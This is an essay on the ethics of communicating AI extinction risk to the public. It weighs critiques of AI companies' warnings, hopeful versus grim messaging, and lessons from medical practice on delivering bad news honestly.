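Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". In a *New York Times* essay of June 2026, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* (Newport), he accuses them of describing the harm their models will do "while acting helpless to do anything about it". He was responding to a report in which Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors and that people could lose control of AI. The company wrote that slowing down would be right if it were possible. Newport took this to mean that Anthropic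 would carry on at full speed as long as less cautious developers did.

Newport told PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that he gets messages from people made miserable by these warnings. Under his blog post on the subject, a reader just entering adulthood wrote, "Hope I have a chance at enjoying adulthood." LeCun also mentions distress among AI company staff, but their fear comes from their own work and colleagues, so this is weak evidence about the effects of public messages. Only surveys and experiments can show how common such distress is.

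Newport concludes that the warnings have arguably done more harm to people's mental health than AI has so far done good. But the distress should be weighed against the harm of leaving people ignorant. Comparing it with AI's benefits would be a mistake even if someone could measure both, because AI would have brought those benefits without the warnings. The harm of ignorance is easy to overlook, since people don't write to Newport about dangers they have never heard of. But voters cannot demand protection from a danger they don't know about, and if careful people keep quiet, the public will hear about it from careless ones.

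On that comparison, distress counts most heavily against warnings that add little. Someone who learned from the first serious warning may get only renewed fear from the fiftieth. Distress also counts against warning people who can do nothing, and against the show of helplessness that Newport dislikes. A campaigner can avoid appearing helpless by describing the danger and then asking for support for a particular law.

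### Companies that warn and keep building

Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. He argues that AI companies have only two possible positions, both of which he calls "monstrous". If they believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and lobby to make their rivals stop. If they don't, they are, in his view, frightening millions of people for money.

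This dilemma combines three charges that need different evidence. A company is insincere if it does not believe its warnings, and hypocritical if it believes them but acts as though it did not. It is using the warnings as marketing if it issues them to sell a product, attract investors or obtain a favourable law, whether or not it believes them.

Executives' warnings would look insincere if they privately dismissed the danger or discovered it only once there was money in it. Most of the evidence suggests otherwise. If executives soften their fears for the press, as Coxon said, they are doing the opposite of what a sales pitch requires. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page discussion of the danger from 2013 between Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Alexander adds that experts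 outside the companies are just as worried as those inside.

Marcus and Ball reject the forecasts but accept that many of the forecasters are sincere. Even Newport seemed to agree a few days after his essay, when PBS asked him what the companies gained from such talk. He listed several possible motives but said the main explanation was Silicon Valley's culture, where talk of machines replacing humanity is normal. If he is right, the companies are not cynical in the way his second position describes.

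Sincere people can still have a conflict of interest, which Jecker and colleagues describe as a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to distort someone's judgement. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker sensibly argues that people who work in technology can explain the choices within AI but "shouldn't lead ethics debates in the public square". The same caution applies to those who dismiss the danger. LeCun runs an AI company, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, finds that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that the warnings are a plot.

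Hypocrisy is easier to investigate, because everyone can see that the companies keep building AI. In 2023 Marcus asked signers of the extinction statement, "why are you working on this at all?" The usual answer is that someone less careful would do it instead. Newport replies that another person's wrongdoing doesn't give anyone the right to do the same. He writes that when the American biotech industry grew worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, it lobbied for limits instead of rushing to clone humans before China could.

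Newport goes too far in claiming that "every reasonable ethical system" would require a worried company to stop. Someone who judges actions by their results could continue if they were confident that a careful leader made catastrophe less likely. But this is also the conclusion a profitable company would most like to reach, so outsiders should ask for proof. A good test is whether the company works for rules that would bind it as well as its rivals, and whether it would still support them if they made it lose its lead. Amodei's call to slow the whole industry is a start, though making that call is easier than complying with a slowdown would be.

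To show that companies' AI warnings are marketing, a critic would have to show that the warnings bring in money or influence and that companies issue them for that reason. Marcus says that whenever people scream that AI will kill everyone, investors "toss in billions more". But AI also became much more capable over the same period, which would have attracted investors anyway. Newport suggests that warnings make a company look important before it sells shares, help it recruit engineers who share its outlook, and encourage regulations that small rivals can't afford to meet. LeCun also dislikes the warnings, but he calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

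Two episodes from 2026 show how hard this is to settle:

- In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public as too dangerous, and in June it released a version with safeguards. Newport suspects a publicity stunt. But the US government then put the models on an export-control list, citing national security, and Anthropic had to disable access for a time. If the warning was an advertisement, it was an expensive one.
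- Newport told PBS that Amodei and Sam Altman both softened their predictions of mass unemployment at about the time their companies began talking to bankers about selling shares. This suggests that they do consider how investors will react to frightening messages, but also that they thought this particular message was bad for business. Newport adds that the companies then began to talk more about self-improving AI.

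Even if a critic proved all three charges, the warnings could still be true. A doctor who smokes may be right about cigarettes. Hypocrites lose the standing to blame others for what they do themselves, but a warning's credibility can rest on evidence. Proof of insincerity would do more damage because it would remove one reason to trust the company's word, but it would not undermine the evidence that independent researchers have gathered.

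Requiring AI companies to keep quiet about risks in order to stay in business also carries a danger. A commenter on Newport's blog post *Dear AI Companies* compared AI firms with the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their products posed grave risks and worked to conceal them. Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products and affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. A company whose staff feared a catastrophe could give customers that kind of reassurance only by misleading them. Newport has a good case for demanding that such a company stop building, but if it stopped warning and carried on building, the public would face the same danger and know less about it.

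### If the danger were shown to be real

If new evidence showed conclusively that AI had a serious chance of killing everyone, the objection that the forecasts are unfounded would disappear. Some forecasters might have been right by luck, but that would be no reason for them to keep quiet. Criticism of the companies would become far more serious, but it would be criticism of what they build, and it would give them more reason to disclose what they know.

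If a grim forecast were known to be true, the harm to hearers would be the only remaining reason to say less. The forecast would frighten a ten-year-old at least as much as a false one, and adults could not honestly comfort the child by saying that the experts were probably wrong.

That reason's weight would depend less on how likely the catastrophe was than on whether anyone could still prevent it. Sparing voters and legislators the distress of knowing would be indefensible if governments could prevent it by acting within a year. If nothing could prevent it, a warning would protect nobody, although some people would still want to know how long they might have. LeCun's complaint is about people who believe that nothing can be done. If they are wrong, a speaker who tells them only about the danger leaves out what they most need to hear, which is that something can still be done.

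## The case for hopeful messages, and whether they are honest

Most people who favour hopeful messages do not play down the danger. The Center for AI Safety, for example, organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. They worry, as Yann LeCun does, that frightened listeners will give up. Experiments can test whether hopeful messages make people act, but a message that makes people act may still be dishonest.

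Honesty can also be a reason to mention hope, since some listeners hear "a serious chance" as "certain". A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten per cent can also tell them that this means a ninety per cent chance of avoiding it.

### Hopeful messages in use

The Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety* advises readers to mention the engineers, researchers and policymakers working on safeguards, because reassurance combined with concrete action "makes the topic feel solvable, not hopeless". The Center's longer guide lists reasons for hope: the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to government evaluations, and thirty countries coordinate through similar institutes. ControlAI gives its volunteers the line "This is a Solvable Issue", on the grounds that policy proposals exist, many experts are working on the problem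 and people have managed powerful technologies safely before.

Most of this is evidence of effort, which is weaker than evidence of success. Many experts have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, for example, and it is still not commercially available. The American institute is also a weak example, because the government dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025. And a problem can feel solvable even if it is not. However, the Center does tell readers that nobody in AI safety has all the answers, and advises them to share their own uncertainty.

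Other hopeful messages describe a future worth having. In 2015 two Oxford researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, proposed "existential hope", the chance of something extremely good happening, as a counterpart to existential risk. The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, now runs a programme under that name. In the podcast on its *Existential Hope* page, experts describe what a positive future looks like to them. The institute's rationale, in *Existential Hope Workshops Reports*, is that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine". It has also published two scenarios of plausible AI futures, including their trade-offs, and a free course on imagining hopeful ones. In a forum post announcing the course, elte wrote that it probably held few new ideas for readers already worried about AI but was an accessible introduction for newcomers.

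Some of the funding for these hopeful messages comes from people who are afraid of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, recommended a $485,000 grant to expand the programme (Future of Life Institute, *Foresight Institute*, 2026).

The best-known hopeful vision is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what powerful AI could do for health, poverty, government and work "if everything goes right". He suggests that discoveries as important as the gene-editing technique CRISPR could come at least ten times as fast. He explains that Anthropic had said little about such benefits because markets would probably deliver many of them anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks, and because a company that praises its own product sounds like a propagandist. He wrote the essay because he thought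 fear was not enough and "we need hope as well".

Amodei's essay is honest framing. He calls his predictions guesses, and his much grimmer figure for the chance of catastrophe is public. But the essay describes life after everything has gone right, which doesn't indicate how likely that is. Readers may well remember the cures and forget that they depend on everything going right.

### Bengio's path and Roher's film

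Yoshua Bengio has sounded both more hopeful and more alarmed during 2026. In January he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. His hope comes from research on what he calls Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025. Scientist AI would be trained to predict what is true, would have no goals of its own, and could check what other AIs were about to do. In a spring interview with the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said about eight months of mathematical work had shown him conditions under which such a system would almost never do serious harm of its own accord.

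Yet in September, Bengio warned in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) that humanity was "losing control" of AI. In his October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI under human control, but that he did not expect enough regulation in time. The headline of his November interview with CBS News was "We're racing towards huge dangers".

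These statements are consistent. Bengio is confident that a safe method exists, but much less confident that anyone will use it before the companies build something dangerous. His mathematical guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse of AI, and he told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was now probably a greater risk than loss of control. The full version of Scientist AI would also need more computing power than LawZero can afford. *Fortune*'s headline, that he had "found a fix for AI's biggest risks", left all this out. A reader who saw only the headline might think the danger was nearly over. But Bengio admitted to Goldman that few people who work on catastrophic risk share his view.

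Bengio also has a stake in promoting hope. Canada and Germany awarded his organization, LawZero, 300 million Canadian dollars in September, and his open letter urges AI company staff to leave their jobs and join work like his. Anyone who suspects AI companies of profiting from fear has as much reason to be wary of his hopeful message. Bengio is unusually frank about this, saying that everyone, "including me", wants to feel good about their work and that this creates a bias.

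The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, presents both hopeful and fearful views of AI. Roher, about to become a father, asks more than 40 people about AI, including Sam Altman and Amodei. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology says he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". Another interviewee says there has never been a better time to have a child. The directors do not say which view is right, according to Silverstein in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*.

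The film's subtitle describes Roher's own position. In an Associated Press interview carried by Sentinel Colorado, he said he was not an optimist and did not believe AI would be the apocalypse: "I believe it is both at the same time". He takes comfort in the idea that people can still steer AI towards the good, and thinks things will be OK if people are careful. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, the producer Daniel Kwan says he hopes viewers will leave with "a sense of agency", and describes showing the film to high school students in Salt Lake City. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page lists proposed laws and design standards, and has an invitation for viewers to join a movement.

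In *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist*, Coak reports learning a lot from the film but still having "the same anxiety". A more serious complaint is that the film's hopeful half is too easy on its experts. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, points out that they promise digital tutors and doctors for everyone, and that Roher does not press them enough on who will get these things. It is fair to ask them how AI would come to provide medical care to everyone, just as Gary Marcus demands that grim forecasters explain how an AI would kill everyone.

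### Plato's lie and Bok's test

The noble lie that Hans Jonas considered comes from Plato's *Republic*. Socrates proposes telling the citizens of an ideal city that the earth is their mother and that they grew inside it. They would also be told that god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. The story is false, but Socrates hopes it will make people care for the city and one another, and accept their places. Earlier he compares useful falsehoods to medicine, which only doctors should handle, and concludes that rulers may lie for the good of the city but citizens may not lie to their rulers.

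The equivalent for AI would be to tell the public that experts have the danger under control, so that people stay calm. Hardly anyone defends this openly, but the reasoning is tempting. People reason like Plato's rulers when they know bad news, doubt that others could bear it and think others would behave better without knowing it.

In *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok explains why people who lie with good intentions are poor judges of their own case. They know they mean well, so they overrate the good a lie will do, and they underrate the chance of discovery and the damage to trust. Bok asks them to look first for a truthful alternative, and then to consider whether they could defend the lie to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. She is stricter about lies told to a whole public. She argues that in a democracy, a deceptive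 practice is justified only if people can debate it openly and consent to it in advance.

Unmarked police cars pass this test, but Lyndon Johnson's 1964 election campaign does not. He presented himself as the candidate of peace while his administration was planning to escalate the war in Vietnam, and he could hardly have asked voters to approve of that deception beforehand.

False reassurance about AI also fails, for practical as well as moral reasons. If the public agreed to let scientists hide bad news to keep up morale, people would stop believing scientists' good news, and the policy would defeat itself. Unmarked police cars, by contrast, still work when drivers know about them. Some people would say in advance that they'd rather not know bad news, but a speaker can respect that by keeping quiet, without lying.

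### Effective or honest

Hopeful campaigners are more likely to leave out caveats than to lie. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the same temptation in 1989, though he was talking about frightening messages. He told *Discover* magazine that scientists must tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but that they also want to make the world better, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. So they have to offer "scary scenarios", he said, and "make little mention of any doubts". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant "being both".

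Opponents often quoted the passage without that last sentence. In a 1996 letter published by the American Physical Society, Schneider complained that vested interests were using partial quotations to claim that he advocated exaggeration. He explained that he had been criticising the soundbite culture that put scientists in this position. He proposed choosing metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with longer, accessible writing that included the caveats. Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, recommends his later essay "Mediarology" on the subject.

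This defence did not persuade the first commenter on Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), which printed the fuller quotation. The commenter saw no substantial difference from the cut version and thought it still supported unethical behaviour. This is too harsh, since Schneider's last sentence rejects trading honesty for effect. But "balance" was an unfortunate word, because it suggests that a scientist might properly give up a little honesty for more attention.

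Hopeful speakers have the same problem in reverse, since their doubts are about the good news. Schneider's first remedy suits them well, because a sentence like "I think there is a way through, and I'm not sure we'll take it" is short enough for a television clip. His second is less reliable, because most people who hear a cheerful slogan will never read the long essay that contains the bad news.

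### What hope requires

Most philosophers think that to hope for something is to want it and to believe it possible, though not certain. Someone can hope to win a case that their lawyer expects them to lose, without being wrong about the odds. On this view, a speaker who thinks catastrophe is likely can offer hope without pretending to expect a good outcome.

In "Climate Change: Against Despair" (2014), the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon uses this idea to answer people who despair about the climate because they think cutting their own emissions is futile or makes no difference. She treats despair as the loss of hope, and argues that these judgements are unsound and that hope is also worth having because it helps people act effectively. By the same reasoning, a student who has heard a grim forecast about AI need not despair just because the odds look bad.

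McKinnon's case is harder to make for AI. Climate change comes in degrees, so a tonne of carbon dioxide that nobody emits does a little good even if the world misses every target. But extinction is all or nothing, so a letter to a senator about superintelligence may achieve nothing unless enough other people write too. A more general objection is that if hope needs only a possibility, "there is hope" is true of almost anything, including a lottery ticket, and gives a listener very little information.

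Adrienne Martin offers a richer account of hope in *How We Hope* (2013). She imagines two cancer patients who join the same drug trial. Both want a cure and know that the chance of one is below one per cent. One patient barely thinks about that chance, while the other relies on it to keep going. Their desires and estimates are the same, so the second patient's greater hope must consist of something else. Martin argues that this patient treats the chance as good enough to justify hopeful plans, thoughts and feelings. Her estimate should follow the evidence, but she can decide how to live with that estimate on other grounds, such as whether hope does her good.

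Roher's hope seems to be of this kind. In the film his wife, pregnant at the time, says that the world is always ending but also always beginning. "I choose to believe that", he told Hershberg, in *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*. A new father can choose which of two true thoughts to live by, and say so in public without misleading anyone about the odds, even though nobody can simply choose to believe that the risk is five per cent rather than fifty.

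One objection to Martin is that people also hope against their better judgement. Someone may keep hoping that a former partner will return, while thinking that the chance doesn't justify making any plans and that daydreaming about it only does harm. Martin's account fits deliberate hope better than this kind, but public speakers offer deliberate hope.

If she is right, listeners need some idea of the odds to decide what the chance justifies. A speaker who conveys hope without the odds makes that decision for them. A one-in-five chance of survival, for example, may be an excellent reason to join a campaign but a poor reason to feel calm.

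### Two speakers who say "this is solvable"

Bok's test can be adapted to messages that contain no lie by asking whether listeners would feel deceived if they learned the speaker's private probability of catastrophe. Suppose two volunteers repeat ControlAI's line to an audience that the danger from AI is solvable. One privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other at 80 per cent. Most of the audience will probably take "solvable" to mean that people can deal with the problem, and probably will if they make a serious effort.

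People who learned the first volunteer's figure might be shocked that anyone would accept a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying, and some would wish they had been told the number. But few would feel deceived, because they had understood that the danger was serious and that people would probably get through it, which is what the volunteer believes. They would have more reason to complain if the volunteer had said the problem was under control.

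Most people who learned the second volunteer's figure would feel deceived, because the volunteer had encouraged them while expecting disaster. Ferry passengers would feel the same if their captain had called a leak fixable while expecting the ship to sink.

But the second volunteer may have been sincere. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 88 per cent if companies keep racing and 8 per cent if governments stop the race, and they think governments have a one-in-ten chance of stopping it. Their overall estimate is then nine-tenths of 88 plus one-tenth of 8, which is 80 per cent. On these numbers the problem is solvable, because government action would cut the risk from 88 per cent to 8. The volunteer misled the audience only by leaving out how unlikely they think that action is.

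They can still say "solvable" if they also say what they expect to happen: "This is solvable, but I expect us to fail unless governments stop the race, and they won't do that until far more people demand it." This still offers hope in McKinnon's sense and gives listeners something to do. Listeners who later learned of the 80 per cent figure would have little reason to feel tricked.

A misleading message can also pass the test. Suppose the first volunteer thinks the danger depends entirely on facts about the technology that nobody can change, so the risk is 5 per cent whatever anyone does. The audience might not mind that figure, but calling the problem "solvable" would still mislead them by implying that action could help. Speakers should therefore also ask how far they think action would lower the risk. Someone who thinks it could fall from 88 per cent to 8 has more reason to call the problem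 "solvable" than someone who thinks it will stay at 5.

ControlAI's guide gives every volunteer the same line, whatever they believe about the odds. Volunteers who use it have to work out for themselves what to add to make it honest.

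## The case for fitting the truth to the listener, as doctors do

ControlAI's volunteers give everyone the same message. A doctor with bad news is talking to one patient, and can first find out what she knows and how much she wants to hear. Some people think anyone who believes a grim forecast should do the same. Medicine is a useful model because doctors hid the truth for years before they began telling it, and researchers have studied the effects on patients.

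### How medicine changed its mind

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors in Chicago, 90 per cent of whom preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Even those who did tell often avoided the word, according to Tomori, Angelos and Bennett in *Communication*. The doctors said they had learned from experience to keep quiet, but their other answers suggested that they had started from personal feeling. In an earlier survey in Philadelphia, one doctor described a patient who seemed healthy until he learned his diagnosis, then lost interest in life and declined steadily until he died. The story doesn't show how much of his decline was due to the news rather than the cancer.

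In a 1950 study, 89 per cent of 100 cancer patients and 82 per cent of 100 people without known cancer said they wanted to know about a cancer diagnosis. The public was less sure that other people should be told. According to *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, between 60 and 64 per cent of respondents in American surveys from 1948 to 1962 gave a clear yes when asked whether doctors should tell people that they have cancer.

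Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave Oken's questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital in 1977 (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). Of the 264 who replied, 97 per cent preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Doctors who favoured openness may have been more likely to reply, but that cannot explain the whole reversal. Even if every doctor who didn't reply preferred not to tell, about 37 per cent of the 699 would have favoured telling, compared with 10 per cent in Oken's Chicago survey.

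The change came partly because better treatment let doctors offer more hope along with the diagnosis, and partly because of lawsuits. LSU Law's *Changing Values* describes how a few American courts in the 1960s and early 1970s held that patients were entitled to know a treatment's risks before consenting to it, and how legal scholars built the theory of informed consent on those rulings. The American Medical Association's code did not mention honesty with patients until 1980, according to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*.

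Evidence about patients' welfare had little to do with the change in doctors' policy. The doctors of 1977 also cited clinical experience, and they were less willing than the doctors Oken surveyed to let research change their minds. Experience had convinced two generations of doctors of opposite policies, which is a reason to be careful with similar testimony about AI. Nate Soares has found that officials respond well to blunt warnings, and Cal Newport hears from people whom the warnings make miserable. Both are probably reporting accurately, but neither hears from a representative sample of listeners.

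### Before you tell, ask

Once doctors had agreed to tell, they had to learn how. Baile, Buckman and colleagues (2000), in *SPIKES*, polled cancer specialists at a 1998 conference and found that more than half thought the hardest part of giving bad news was being honest without taking away hope. About four in ten had no training in it. The protocol they proposed has six steps:

1. Setting. The doctor rehearses the conversation, finds a private room, sits down, silences the pager and lets the patient choose who else should be there.
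2. Perception. The doctor asks what the patient already understands, for example why she thinks she had the scan. The answer reveals mistakes and unrealistic expectations.
3. Invitation. The doctor asks how much she wants to know. She might want every detail, or only a sketch of the results and more time on the treatment plan. If she declines the details, the doctor offers to answer questions later or to talk to a relative.
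4. Knowledge. The doctor warns her that bad news is coming, gives it in plain words and small pieces, and checks that she has understood. Baile and colleagues advise against excessive bluntness, and also against saying that nothing more can be done, because doctors can still treat pain when they cannot cure.
5. Emotions. The doctor waits, notices how the patient reacts, and acknowledges it with a remark such as "I wish the news were better". Other matters have to wait until she is calmer.
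6. Strategy and summary. If she is ready, they agree on a plan that reflects what she cares about.

In the second and third steps, the doctor follows the rule "before you tell, ask", so that the patient decides how much she hears. Whatever the doctor then tells her in the fourth step must be true. A doctor who calls a tumour "a bit of a shadow" because the patient looks fragile has skipped the invitation and made the choice for her.

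The evidence for the protocol as a whole is thin. Workshops made doctors more confident in using it, but Baile and colleagues acknowledged that it was not based entirely on data and that they did not yet know whether patients would find it helpful.

### When a doctor may keep quiet

The physician Mack Lipkin objected to the new openness in *Newsweek* in June 1979, arguing that patients often misunderstand medical language, so telling them "the whole truth" is usually impossible. In *On Telling Patients the Truth*, he judged a deception by whether the doctor meant it to benefit the patient or the doctor. Sissela Bok's warning about well-meant lies applies to doctors too.

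A narrower version of Lipkin's view survives in law as therapeutic privilege, which lets a doctor withhold information when disclosure would itself seriously harm the patient. American and British courts have kept the privilege but restricted it. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court warned that without tight limits the privilege might "devour the disclosure rule itself", since nearly all bad news upsets people. The court also ruled that doctors may not withhold the truth merely because it might lead a patient to refuse a treatment they think she needs. The UK Supreme Court took a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

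An AI company that kept its fears from the public to spare people distress would be claiming a therapeutic privilege over millions of people it had never examined. If it also worried that frightened voters would demand a halt to its work, it would be withholding a risk to keep people from refusing, which the American court forbade doctors to do.

Doctors can also withhold the truth because they guess wrongly what a patient wants. Miklos Arato died of pancreatic cancer in 1981, and his doctors never told him how few patients survive it. He had not asked how long he had, so they concluded that he did not want to know, and they feared that statistics would destroy his hope. But he had ticked a box on a clinic form saying that he wanted the truth if he was seriously ill. His family sued, and in 1993 the Supreme Court of California ruled for the doctors, declining to require them to give statistics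 on life expectancy. Tomori and colleagues see the case as a relapse into paternalism, which the doctors could have avoided by asking Arato whether he wanted to know.

### The right not to know

Some patients do not want to hear bad news about their health. The standard example is Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and that no treatment can stop. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a direct genetic test has been able to show whether they have. Before testing began, most people at risk said in surveys that they would take a test, but in most countries where researchers have counted, about a fifth or fewer have done so. People who seek the test usually have counselling first and can withdraw at any stage, even when the result is ready. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights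 and biomedicine protects people's wish not to know such things about their own health.

Asking people whether they want a piece of news hints that there is some. In a case the High Court in London decided in 2020, a man with Huntington's disease had forbidden his doctors to tell his pregnant daughter about it, fearing that she might kill herself or have an abortion. She learned of it by accident after the birth, later tested positive, and sued. The judge held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality, but that they had not breached it. Asking her whether she wanted to know about a serious inherited illness in the family would have revealed much of the news.

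A patient's right not to know allows a clinic to withhold an unwanted result, but not to tell the patient that the result was clear. Professionals are also bad at guessing who wants to know what. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study from an Islamic cultural context, nearly all healthcare providers favoured telling patients the diagnosis, but only 6.7 per cent favoured telling them a poor prognosis, compared with 36.3 per cent of patients. People who want to know may still trust the doctor's judgement. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004), in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, surveyed 246 people in Tokyo and found that about 70 per cent of those who wanted full and immediate disclosure would still let the doctor decide.

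### What an honest prognosis does to patients

The doctors of 1961 feared that the truth would cause lasting harm. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies of what happens when doctors tell people with incurable cancer what to expect. The largest study that measured mood followed 590 patients at six American cancer centres. Patients whose doctors had given them an estimate of their life expectancy judged it more accurately, and the study found no link between disclosure and sadness, worry, depression or a worse relationship with the doctor. Another study recorded consultations with 265 patients. Discussing prognosis made no difference to the relationship in the first week, and after three months patients who had discussed it felt a stronger alliance with their doctors.

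Other studies linked fuller disclosure to distress in some patients. Among 86 men with advanced cancer, those who reported fuller discussions were less depressed. But men who thought they had little time left were more anxious if their oncologist reported a full discussion. In an Austrian study of 50 lung cancer patients, those who asked for survival figures and got them were more distressed than those who declined them.

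None of these studies could randomly choose which real patients were told the truth, so doctors may have been franker with patients who seemed able to cope. Experiments avoid this problem by using volunteers who watch filmed consultations. In a Dutch trial with 50 healthy women, the women sweated more, a sign of stress, when the doctor on screen said the cancer was incurable. Their sweating then fell faster if the doctor promised continued support, and the women who heard that promise also remembered more of what the doctor had said. A similar Italian trial did not find better recall. The news is evidently distressing at the time, but the review found little sign that it usually does lasting damage.

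Patients' hope depends less on survival figures than doctors fear. When 126 Australian patients with metastatic cancer rated ways of giving a prognosis, they split almost evenly over whether survival statistics were hopeful, not hopeful or neither. But 82 per cent rated euphemisms as not hopeful, and 91 per cent said the same of a doctor who seemed nervous. In a separate experiment, 505 people, most of whom had had cancer, compared a single median survival time with a best, typical and worst case. The three scenarios conveyed hope to 68 per cent and the median to 44 per cent, even though the scenarios included a worst case shorter than the median.

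AI forecasters are like doctors who don't know how an illness will develop. *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* (Etkind, Weetman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 205 studies and found that patients usually want doctors to be open about uncertainty. It found little evidence that such openness reduces hope in patients who want the conversation, and mixed evidence on distress. A bare "I don't know" can damage trust, so doctors do better to explain why the outcome is uncertain and give a range. Some doctors misuse uncertainty by stressing it to keep up a hope they don't share.

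Such false hope does harm. Medical Economics reports a study led by the oncologist Jane Weeks, who asked 917 patients with advanced lung or colon cancer about their chances of living six months. The patients overestimated their chances, and those who expected to live that long were more than twice as likely to prefer life-extending treatment to comfort care. Patients who preferred life-extending treatment were treated more aggressively but lived no longer than the others, after the researchers adjusted for how ill they were. Optimism may not have caused the choice, since people who want to fight an illness may convince themselves that their odds are better. A citizen who wrongly believes that engineers have solved AI safety could likewise oppose a costly precaution they would otherwise support.

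Doctors also bring up death selectively. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, a review about an aggressive brain cancer, cites recordings in which doctors mentioned death most often to overcome a patient's resistance to a treatment. A campaigner who mentions extinction only when a listener hesitates over a petition uses the same tactic.

### A grim forecast for someone who asks

The nearest precedent for applying this to AI comes from climate change. In an advice column, Yale Climate Connections (2018) took a reader in Charleston, South Carolina, through SPIKES after he asked how to tell people that the sea might submerge their city. The column suggests asking neighbours what flooding they have noticed before offering any facts, and ends by inviting a worried friend to a meeting with city planners. The fourth step is the weakest because it replaces a warning of "catastrophic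 consequences" with a kinder statement that the problem is serious and everyone should work on a plan. This leaves out how bad things could get, and the Australian patients disliked that kind of euphemism.

People have compared the danger from AI to a terminal illness without working through the protocol doctors use. In *You will be OK*, posted on an online forum around New Year 2026, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, tried to comfort young people and advised them not to dwell on outcomes they could not control. One reader answered that people with terminal cancer can find a kind of "okayness" without denying what is coming. Another, who had worked with hospice patients, pointed out that medicine tells people the good and the bad before they choose a treatment. Barak had also skipped the protocol's second step. He wrote mainly about catastrophe, while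 several readers were at least as worried about jobs, and he later agreed that he had addressed "only part, and maybe not the most important part" of their fears.

Nobody appears to have published a full version of SPIKES for AI, so the one below was written for this report. It rewrites Evan Hubinger's September post, in which he gave a ten per cent chance of extinction and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet. Suppose a woman has seen the post and asks her cousin, an AI researcher who agrees with it, whether it is true.

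The cousin suggests a walk instead of replying by text. He asks what she has heard, and learns that she thinks scientists have calculated a date by which everyone will die. He asks, "Do you want to know how likely I think it is, or would you rather hear what people are doing about it?" She wants to know how likely it is.

"I'm afraid I do think it's serious," he says. "Nobody has calculated a date. But AI may become much more capable than we are, and we don't yet know how to make sure it wouldn't turn against us. If it did, it could kill everyone. My company has no plan for that yet. I'd put the chance at a bit over one in ten in the next ten years. That's only my judgement, and some people who know the field well think I'm badly wrong."

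She says nothing for a while. He waits, then tells her it frightens him too. When she asks what she is supposed to do, he asks what worries her most, and she says her son. He tells her he is still saving for his own children's education, because he thinks they will probably need it. He offers to help her write to her representative about a law he supports, and says she can ring him whenever the subject keeps her awake.

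This version contains everything in Hubinger's post that she asked about, including the death of everyone and the missing plan. If she reread the post, she would find nothing that her cousin had hidden. It would also pass Soares's test, which concerns what a speaker says, not how gently. A reader quoted in *What do I tell the people who I know* wonders about claiming to be only "mildly concerned" so that others will listen, but the cousin could not honestly say that, however gently he put it.

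### Where the comparison breaks down

The cousin could ask first because he had one listener, but Hubinger could not ask the people who saw his post what they knew or whether they wanted to hear more. A writer can put a warning at the top and leave the details to a later page, but readers will already have learned the worst from a headline. Medicine offers little guidance here, since Etkind and colleagues found few studies even of written messages about an uncertain prognosis. The model works best for private conversations and for talks where the audience asks the questions. It is less useful for posts and broadcasts, which need their own rules. When talking to children, the speaker must also judge what a child can understand.

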